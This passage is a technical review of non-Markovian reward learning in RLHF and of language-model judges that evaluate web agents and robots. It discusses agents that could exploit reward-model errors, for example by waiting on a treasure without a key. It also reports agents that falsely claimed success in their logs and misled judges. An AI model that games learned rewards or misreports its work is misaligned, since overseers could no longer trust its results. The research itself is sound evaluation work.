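Knowing the step number isn't always enough either. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove this with a small example in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. There are two states, A and B, and the next state is always random. The agent succeeds if it chooses action 2 until B first appears, and action 1 from then on. In a three-step episode that starts in A, four sequences of states are equally likely. The right action is ambiguous only if the agent is in A at step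 three, because B may or may not have appeared at step two. Either choice fails in one of the four sequences. A policy that uses only the current state and the step number therefore succeeds at most three-quarters of the time, while a policy that remembers earlier states can always succeed.

Some history-dependent rewards don't require a policy with memory, because a policy needs memory only when the past changes what the agent should do next. For example, *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) delays every reward by a fixed number of steps and gives any remaining reward at the end. The reward at each step then depends on the past, but each trajectory's total reward is unchanged, so the best memoryless policy remains the best. The delay still makes learning harder in practice.

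### Passing the hidden state to the agent

Early and colleagues give the agent the memory that the reward model has already learned. After each step, the reward model updates its hidden state and calculates the agent's reward. The agent then chooses its next action using the ordinary state with the two numbers of the hidden state appended. The hidden state resets at the start of each episode. If the hidden state contains everything that matters about the past, standard training algorithms work without modification.

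For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on the exact reward, some with the true hidden state and some without it. They then scored every agent by the exact reward. Agents without the hidden state did poorly even when trained on the exact reward, so a better reward model could not have fixed this.

Agents trained with the third LSTM model, which passes the current step directly to its reward predictor, came closest in performance to agents given the exact reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTM models learned to collect the maximum of 49 points for standing on the pad. Only those trained with the third model reliably learned to take off and hover, which earned them about 200 points at their peak.

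Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state is easier to use than the true one, and that the learned reward gives the agent better guidance. In Lunar Lander, the exact reward is the same everywhere in the hover zone. The learned reward is higher in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone. It is slightly negative near the edges of the screen, where the craft risks ending the episode early, and it gives some reward along the way from the pad to the hover zone. These differences are errors by the standard of the exact reward. For example, the model would rank a high hover above a low one when the two should tie, yet this less accurate ranking may have produced a better agent.

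Another possible explanation is the scale of the inputs. In both of these tasks, the true hidden state is a count of steps, which goes up to 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander, while in the other three tasks it never exceeds 1. An LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, and neural networks often learn poorly when one input is much larger than the rest. Early and colleagues do not mention rescaling the counts. Dividing each count by its maximum and retraining the agents would show how much of the advantage comes from scale.

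The Lunar Lander result also needs some caution because the researchers focused their evaluation on the better half of their reward models for that task, and a typical model might train a worse agent.

### The Preference Transformer with a memoryless policy

In their main tests, Kim and colleagues train an agent that receives only the current state, although its reward depends on history. For each step of the recordings, the Preference Transformer takes the latest 100 steps and outputs a reward, without the importance weight it used to fit the labels. An algorithm designed for Markovian rewards then trains the agent's policy on these rewards.

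The same state and action can therefore have different rewards in different recordings, and the policy's input doesn't show which applies. The learned policy depends partly on how the recorded agents behaved. If most of them collected the key before reaching the treasure, going straight to the treasure looks better than it is. The Preference Transformer's good scores in AntMaze show that training this way can work, perhaps because the ant's best move depends mostly on where it is and how it is moving.

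Kim and colleagues also tested both the Preference Transformer and the recurrent model with a policy that received one piece of history, the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. The table shows average scores, where 100 is expert performance.

| Tasks | Reward model | Memoryless policy | Policy with previous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 37.79 |
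| AntMaze | Recurrent | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| Locomotion | Preference Transformer | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| Locomotion | Recurrent | 70.98 | 51.92 |

All four averages fell, but scores on one of the Hopper tasks rose with both reward models, from 69.0 to 79.8 for the Preference Transformer and from 38.6 to 55.8 for the recurrent model. However, scores on that task varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 29 to 36 points.

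Kim and colleagues think scores fell because the training algorithm assumes a Markovian problem and its settings had been tuned for one. This is plausible, but they don't report retuning the settings for the larger input, so they haven't shown that this was the cause.

The previous reward may also be a poor choice of memory for the agent. In the corridor, an agent returning from the key has just earned 0, the same as an agent that has never touched it. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) gives its policies the total reward so far as a compact substitute for the whole history. If a learned reward gave a point for touching the key, the total would still include that point many steps later, while the previous reward would show it for only one step. But under the exact reward, the total also stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the treasure with the key.

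The test is therefore weak evidence against giving policies memory. It would be stronger evidence if it included a per-step sum model, whose rewards don't depend on the past. If agents trained on that model also got worse when they received the previous reward, the extra input or the untuned settings would be the likely cause. Researchers could also give the policy a summary of the same 100 steps that the reward model reads, which would be closer to Early and colleagues' remedy.

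### Other ways to give the policy a memory

A reward machine is a short list of stages with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes an agent that finds equipment, then mines gold or platinum, and is rewarded only when it reaches a market. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent mined. Standard algorithms work if the policy also receives the current stage. But a designer usually has to define the events that move the machine between stages, and people who judge clips may be unable to list the events they respond to.

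A policy can also learn its own memory. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) jointly trains the policy and the rule that updates its memory to maximise the reward. The agent then doesn't need a hidden state from the reward model, but it has to discover what to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward marks the events to remember from tasks in which it doesn't. The key task is of the second kind, because touching the key gives no reward. An agent has to touch the key and later reach the treasure, probably by chance, before it has any reason to remember the key. A reward model that has learned to track the key can provide that memory from the first episode.

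However, an estimate of a hidden state may be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates the hidden state of the environment from imperfect observations and then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those estimates. Part of the paper's upper bound on the reward error shrinks as people label more comparisons, but the part caused by mistakes in the learned model of the environment does not. Zolnouri and Cayci leave training a policy on such a reward to future work.

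### Rewards that change when the window moves

When an episode is longer than the Preference Transformer's 100-step window, the reward can also change because an earlier event has left the window. Suppose the model has learned to reward being on the treasure only when the window includes a step where the agent touched the key. An agent touches the key at step 10 and then stays on the treasure. At step 109 the window still includes step 10, but at step 110 it starts at step 11, and the reward drops to 0 although nothing in the room has changed. An agent with memory could earn more by going back to the key about every hundred steps, which is not the intended behaviour.

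A smaller mismatch affects any episode. When the model learns from labelled clips, it scores the first step of a clip with no history and the last step with 99 earlier ones. During agent training, it scores almost every step of a long episode with a full window of history. The same action in the same state can therefore get one score near the start of a clip and another in the middle of an episode. Kim and colleagues don't report how much their rewards change with the amount of history, but this would be easy to measure by scoring the same steps with windows of 10, 50 and 100 steps.

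### Data and computation

These experiments took little computing time. Kim and colleagues fitted the Preference Transformer to 1,000 AntMaze comparisons in under ten minutes and trained an agent in about an hour, using one graphics card. Early and colleagues needed up to two hours to train a reward model for a room task and up to eight for Lunar Lander.

The need for data is harder to limit. Kausik and colleagues show that if an algorithm treats every possible history as a separate state, its guarantees get exponentially worse as episodes get longer. Their algorithms avoid part of this problem because only the person's judgement depends on history, while the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action. How much data they still need depends on how complicated the judgement can be, so learning a single bit for the key takes much less data than learning an arbitrary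 rule about the past.

A better Markovian reward may sometimes be an easier way to improve the agent, since a memoryless policy can use it fully. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models preferences for individual state–action pairs and reports that this produces better agents than earlier transformer-based methods.

### Accidental patterns that an agent can exploit

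The recurrent model of Early and colleagues reads each episode from the beginning instead of using a moving window, but its memory can still become inaccurate. They tested their best Key model on a trajectory in which the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there until the end. The hidden state slowly drifted from the values for "on the treasure without the key" to those for "on the treasure with the key", and the model began to reward the agent as if it had the key.

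They suspect that the training data caused this. They made sure that many of the selected trajectories included visits to the treasure with the key, but did not do the same for visits without it. Long stays without the key were therefore probably rare, so a long stay became a sign that the agent had the key. The model's low error on test trajectories did not reveal the problem, because the test trajectories came from the same collection.

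An agent could exploit this error by skipping the key and waiting on the treasure. Early and colleagues found the error with a trajectory they had designed themselves, and they don't report that any trained agent behaved this way. But training searches for behaviour that earns reward, so it can find such errors without anyone looking for them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards that had picked up accidental patterns from preferences. Agents that optimised these rewards moved away from the behaviour in the training data and got high learned rewards but low true ones. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing state information could make the problem worse.

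A Markovian reward model can make a similar mistake by rewarding every step on the treasure, but even a short visit without the key would reveal it. The recurrent model's mistake appears only after a long stay, so testers need trajectories that are as long as the agent's episodes and include behaviour that was rare in the training data.

Early and colleagues suggest that deliberately including visits to the treasure without the key might have reduced the error. When designers don't know which behaviour is missing, they can let the agent train, ask people to label what it does, and then refit the reward model. Kim and colleagues did this in three rounds for the double backflip. If an agent started waiting on the treasure without the key, the next round of clips would probably include that behaviour. But the clips would have to show the agent arriving without the key, because someone who saw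 only the wait couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

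## Judging software agents and robots from whole recordings

Many judges of software agents and robots also receive only the end of a recording. In 2025 and 2026 these judges are often language models, or vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A developer gives the model the user's instruction and a record of what the agent did, and asks whether the agent succeeded. The developer can use the answers to measure agents, to select recordings for training, or as rewards.

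A final-state judge receives only the last screen or video frame. A step-by-step judge scores each action or frame, and a program then combines the scores. A whole-recording judge receives the full sequence and gives one verdict. In practice, many judges are hybrids that receive a text log of every action but only the last screenshot.

### An order placed twice

Suppose a user asks a web agent to order one kettle. The agent adds a kettle to the basket, places the order and reaches a confirmation page. It then goes back and orders a second kettle. The last screen is another confirmation page, which shows one kettle, the right price and the right address.

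The table compares this run with two others. The scores come from idealised judges that make no mistakes about the material they receive. The step-by-step judge receives only the current screen and action. It gives 1 to an action that would normally advance a purchase and 0 to a pointless one.

| Run | Final screen | Steps, total | Steps, average | Whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
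| One order, then back to the product page | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Two orders | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 |

A judge that sees only the final screen can catch a wrong item or an unfinished checkout, but it misses a duplicate order because the second confirmation page looks just like the page after a single order. It also marks the harmless run that ends on the product page as a failure, because nothing on that page shows that the agent bought anything.

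Like the memoryless models in the key example, the step-by-step judge ignores the order of events. It rates adding a kettle to an empty basket as equally useful both times, so adding up the step scores ranks the run with two orders first. Averaging the scores ranks the run with one order first, but still ranks the run with two orders above the one that harmlessly returns to the product page, because the extra purchase adds two highly rated steps that reduce the pointless step's effect on the average. A step judge that was also given the run so far could mark the second purchase as a mistake.

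The whole recording contains two confirmation pages with different order numbers, which is enough to detect the duplicate order. If the first click had led to an error page, even the whole recording might not show whether the shop had accepted the first order.

The user would probably object, since they now have to cancel an order or return a kettle. Whether an expert would label the run a failure depends on the labelling rules, which differ between benchmarks:

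- Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, ask about success and side effects separately, so the run could count as a success with a side effect.
- Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, instruct judges to rate side effects on a separate scale if the agent completed the task. A lasting change that nobody requested gets the lowest rating there.
- *CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, counts a run as failed if it causes an unrequested change that someone has to correct.
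- Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, say that unrequested side effects almost always make the outcome a failure.

A judge's verdict on the same recording can be right under one set of rules and wrong under another. If the question is only whether the agent ordered a kettle, a judge that reads every screen can correctly answer yes. If that answer is wrong under other rules, it is because the question left out something those rules cover, and giving the judge more history won't fix that.

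### A cup dropped and put back

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It lifts the cup, drops it back onto the table, picks it up again and places it on the shelf. A step-by-step judge scores the progress visible in each of ten frames, from 0 for a cup on the table to 1 for a cup on the shelf.

| Recording | Progress in each frame | Average | Average of last three | Final frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
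| No drop | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop and recovery | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow start, no drop | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |

The final frame doesn't show the drop unless the cup is visibly cracked or has spilled something. The recording with the drop has a lower average over all frames, but only because of the lost time. A robot that merely starts late scores even lower. If each step's reward is instead the change in progress, the drop subtracts 0.6 and the recovery adds it back, so all three recordings total 1.

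*RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses a score of this kind to evaluate robots. A vision-language model receives the ordered frames and the positions of objects in the simulator, then gives each frame a progress score. The final score is the average over the last 30% of frames, which *RobotArena ∞* reports aligns well with human progress scores. This is a sensible measure of how far the robot got, but it would give the recovered drop full marks.

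A judge that sees the whole recording can detect the drop, but someone has to decide how much it matters. If the cup is plastic and empty, most people would probably call the attempt a success but still prefer a recording without a drop. If the cup is full of tea, they would probably call the attempt a failure. Someone who judges by the peak-end rule might mark the attempt down for one bad moment in either case.

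Written rules can fail to settle this question. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt, and lists a dropped object among the failures. The robot that drops the cup and recovers it meets this definition of success, but the drop arguably also makes the attempt a failure.

Training labels can also make a drop harder to detect. *Large Reward Models* (2026) labels each frame of successful or demonstration videos by how far through the video it comes, so later frames count as more progress. If a demonstration included a drop 40% of the way through, the frame showing the cup back on the table would be labelled 0.4, while a nearly identical frame at the start would be labelled 0. A model that receives one frame at a time can't match both labels.

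### Expert labels for web agents

To test how well automated judges agree with people, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 recordings of web agents built on four language models. The 351 tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules in business software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and agents' written reasoning. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. Two experts labelled each recording in a subset, and they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

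None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision, which is the share of accepted runs that the experts also called successful. The best judge was GPT-4o, which was given a text description of the final page and a log of all the agent's actions and reasoning. Its precision was 69.8%, and it accepted 83.1% of the runs that the experts called successful.

The same judge found 97% of the runs with repeated actions, and about 80% of its warnings about repetition were correct. It also found 92% of the runs with side effects, but fewer than 8% of its warnings about side effects were correct. The reported percentages imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects and that the judge flagged roughly 860 for them. It would probably flag the second kettle, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the runs in which the experts found no side effects.

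These judges already received the history as text. To test what the final page added, Lù and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the same log with different versions of the page.

| Final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |
| Text only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
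| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |

Removing the final page lowered precision on success by at most 4 points, so the log contained most of the usable information. Adding the page in both forms cut recall on repetitive runs (the share of runs the experts labelled repetitive that the judge also found) from 59% to 17%, even though the log still showed the repeated actions. Lù and colleagues suggest that extra information can distract a judge.

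A judge called NNetNav, which receives summaries of every change during the run, had a precision of 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for the simpler judge, which receives the log and the final page. Both used the Llama 3.3 language model, but they had different instructions and ways of reaching a verdict, so the summaries may not be the cause of the gap.

The log also includes the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead the judge. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked an agent to buy cereal. The agent only added it to the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. A judge that saw only the final page might well have rejected that run, because the page showed no order confirmation.

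### More screenshots or more text

Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language judges on 1,019 recordings from web, mobile and desktop agents. Three people labelled each recording after reading all of it, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. By default, the judges received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of the recordings, but on only 69.7% of a harder set of 284.

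They then changed one input at a time. Varying the number of final screenshots shown to the judges from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the text of the reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts.

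This is good evidence that the text history matters, but weaker evidence that the visual history doesn't, because the text still covered the whole run whenever the researchers removed screenshots. In the kettle example, a judge with one screenshot and the full log could still find both orders.

About two-thirds of all wrong verdicts accepted an incomplete task as a success, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges relying on the agent's own account. But removing the agent's reasoning while keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average, so the account helped judges more than it misled them.

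Long runs were harder to judge. On desktop tasks from another benchmark, OSWorld, the average accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues explain that the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. However, long runs may also be harder to judge for other reasons, and the benchmark's labels came from scripts, which can be wrong. Repeating the screenshot test on long runs alone would show whether the missing screenshots cause the errors.

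*SEAgent* (2025) compares judges that receive only the last screenshot with judges that receive all of them. The argument for using all of them is similar to the kettle example, since a message confirming a flight to London doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date. The table gives the judges' precision on the web recordings that Lù and colleagues collected and on script-labelled recordings of 339 desktop tasks.

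| Judge | Web, last | Web, all | Desktop, last | Desktop, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 72.1% | 46.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, large | 64.5% | 26.2% | 41.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, small | 64.1% | 25.4% | 37.3% | 20.0% |

More screenshots helped GPT-4o, especially on the desktop tasks, but made both Qwen models nearly useless. The researchers suggest that Qwen had too little training on long series of detailed screenshots, which also come close to its input limit. Training the small model on 860 of GPT-4o's evaluations fixed this problem, raising its precision with all the screenshots to 71.6% on the web and 73.9% on the desktop.

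The web comparison may not isolate the effect of seeing more history. The last-screenshot figures for GPT-4o and the large Qwen model match those published by Lù and colleagues, so they may come from that earlier test, which used different instructions. Another experiment on the web recordings varied the number of intermediate screenshots while using the same prompt for GPT-4o and Qwen. Of these experiments, it comes closest to varying only how much history a judge receives. GPT-4o improved with more screenshots, while Qwen got worse.

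None of these studies includes the ideal test, which would use pairs of runs that differ only in an early event, such as an extra order. One judge would assess each run twice with the same instructions, first from the final screen alone and then from the whole recording, and researchers would compare its verdicts with human labels.

### Choosing which screens to read

Rosset and colleagues try to avoid both overloading the judge and leaving out evidence. Their judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and checks each criterion against only the most relevant screenshots. Because a list written in advance can't cover every unwanted action, the verifier also searches the run separately for side effects. In the kettle example, the criterion "the agent ordered a kettle" would pass, but the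 search for side effects should find the extra order.

They compared the verifier with two earlier judges on 246 human-labelled web runs, split into sets of 140 and 106. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. All three judges use the same language model, GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Screenshots | Action log | Kappa, 140 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
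| WebVoyager | All, or the last 30 | No | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | Most relevant | Yes | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | Most relevant to each criterion | Yes | 0.64 | 0.58 |

On the smaller set, the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). It accepted only 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other, but rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

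Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's method of selecting screenshots. But they also report that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement during development, and the verifier's search for side effects also sets it apart from the earlier judges. The comparison shows that the whole design works better, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading more of the run. WebVoyager received nearly every screenshot and still agreed with people much less than the verifier did.

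People can also miss events in a recording. An expert who skims a long run might overlook the second kettle, for example. When annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure, because they learned of a mistake they had overlooked.

### Scoring steps with and without the rest of the run

*CUARewardBench* has human labels for 272 desktop runs and 346 individual steps. The best single model, GLM-4.5V, judged 80% to 82% of the runs correctly, depending on the prompt, but only 67% to 68% of the steps. The annotators deliberately chose hard steps, looking for bad actions that seemed reasonable and good ones that weren't obvious.

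One prompt for judging steps included the run only up to the step being judged, and another included the complete run. With the complete run, GLM-4.5V caught more of the bad steps (68%, up from 45%) but accepted fewer of the good ones (66%, down from 89%), so it was stricter but no more accurate overall. But four of the six models tested with both prompts caught fewer bad steps with the complete run, although the researchers argue that a bad action can look reasonable until its consequences appear. The prompts also asked different questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing later events.

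*SeekJudge* (2026) adds a benchmark of 278 tasks with a human verdict on every run and every step. About 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that called every step correct would be right about 90% of the time. A judge can therefore have high average accuracy on steps and still miss the one action that ruined a run.

### Robot videos

Chen tested a judge on 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were new to its robot-specific training. The judge's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.776 with only the final frame and 0.890 with ten frames from the main camera and the final views from any other cameras. Some of the improvement may come from the additional camera angles or from earlier frames showing where the objects started, so the result doesn't establish that the judge detects events such as a drop.

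*WorldGym* (2025) provides some evidence that the middle of a video matters. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate at recognising success from the first and last frames than from the entire video. However, the two-frame input came from an earlier version of the work, and the researchers found that the wording of the prompt also mattered.

Judges make frequent mistakes even when they see many frames in order. *OSCAR* (2026) gave GPT-5 32 frames from each of 100 real robot videos, half of them successes. GPT-5 matched the human label on 78 videos. It correctly rejected 90% of the failures but also rejected about a third of the successes. Sun and colleagues found the opposite problem in judges of software agents, which were too lenient.

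Other robot judges are too lenient. *D&A* (2026) reports that vision-language models often find progress in failed attempts, because they default to success or rank frames by their position in the video. It proposes having the model describe what happens in the scene before scoring the description against explicit criteria. For the dropped cup, the description should mention the fall, and the criteria can specify how much it lowers the score.

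People can't always judge from the video either. In a collection of 200 videos from the robotics community, Chen's human labeller found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure.

### When the final state is enough

For many tasks, only the result matters. If a user asks an agent to change a setting, it may not matter which menus the agent opened first, as long as it changed nothing else. A script that checks the result can then be more reliable than a model that reads the recording. In tests by Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than that of any language-model judge. On WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, the checks accepted no failed attempts and recognised 92% of the successes.

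Across all the tasks, however, the checks recognised only 56% of the successes. One check rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had replied in a full sentence and the script expected only the park's name. More history wouldn't fix this error, because the script's test of the final answer was too narrow.

A script can also check facts that never appear on screen. In one task from *CUARewardBench*, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but the screenshots didn't show the size of the compressed file. A script could check the file's size directly, whereas a judge couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the agent had succeeded.

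The same approach works for the kettle. A query of the shop's database would show two new orders, even without a recording of how they were placed. The cup's final position doesn't show that it fell. But if the robot's software counted each time the gripper lost an object, a final check could use that count, just as the has-key bit let a memoryless model score the treasure correctly.
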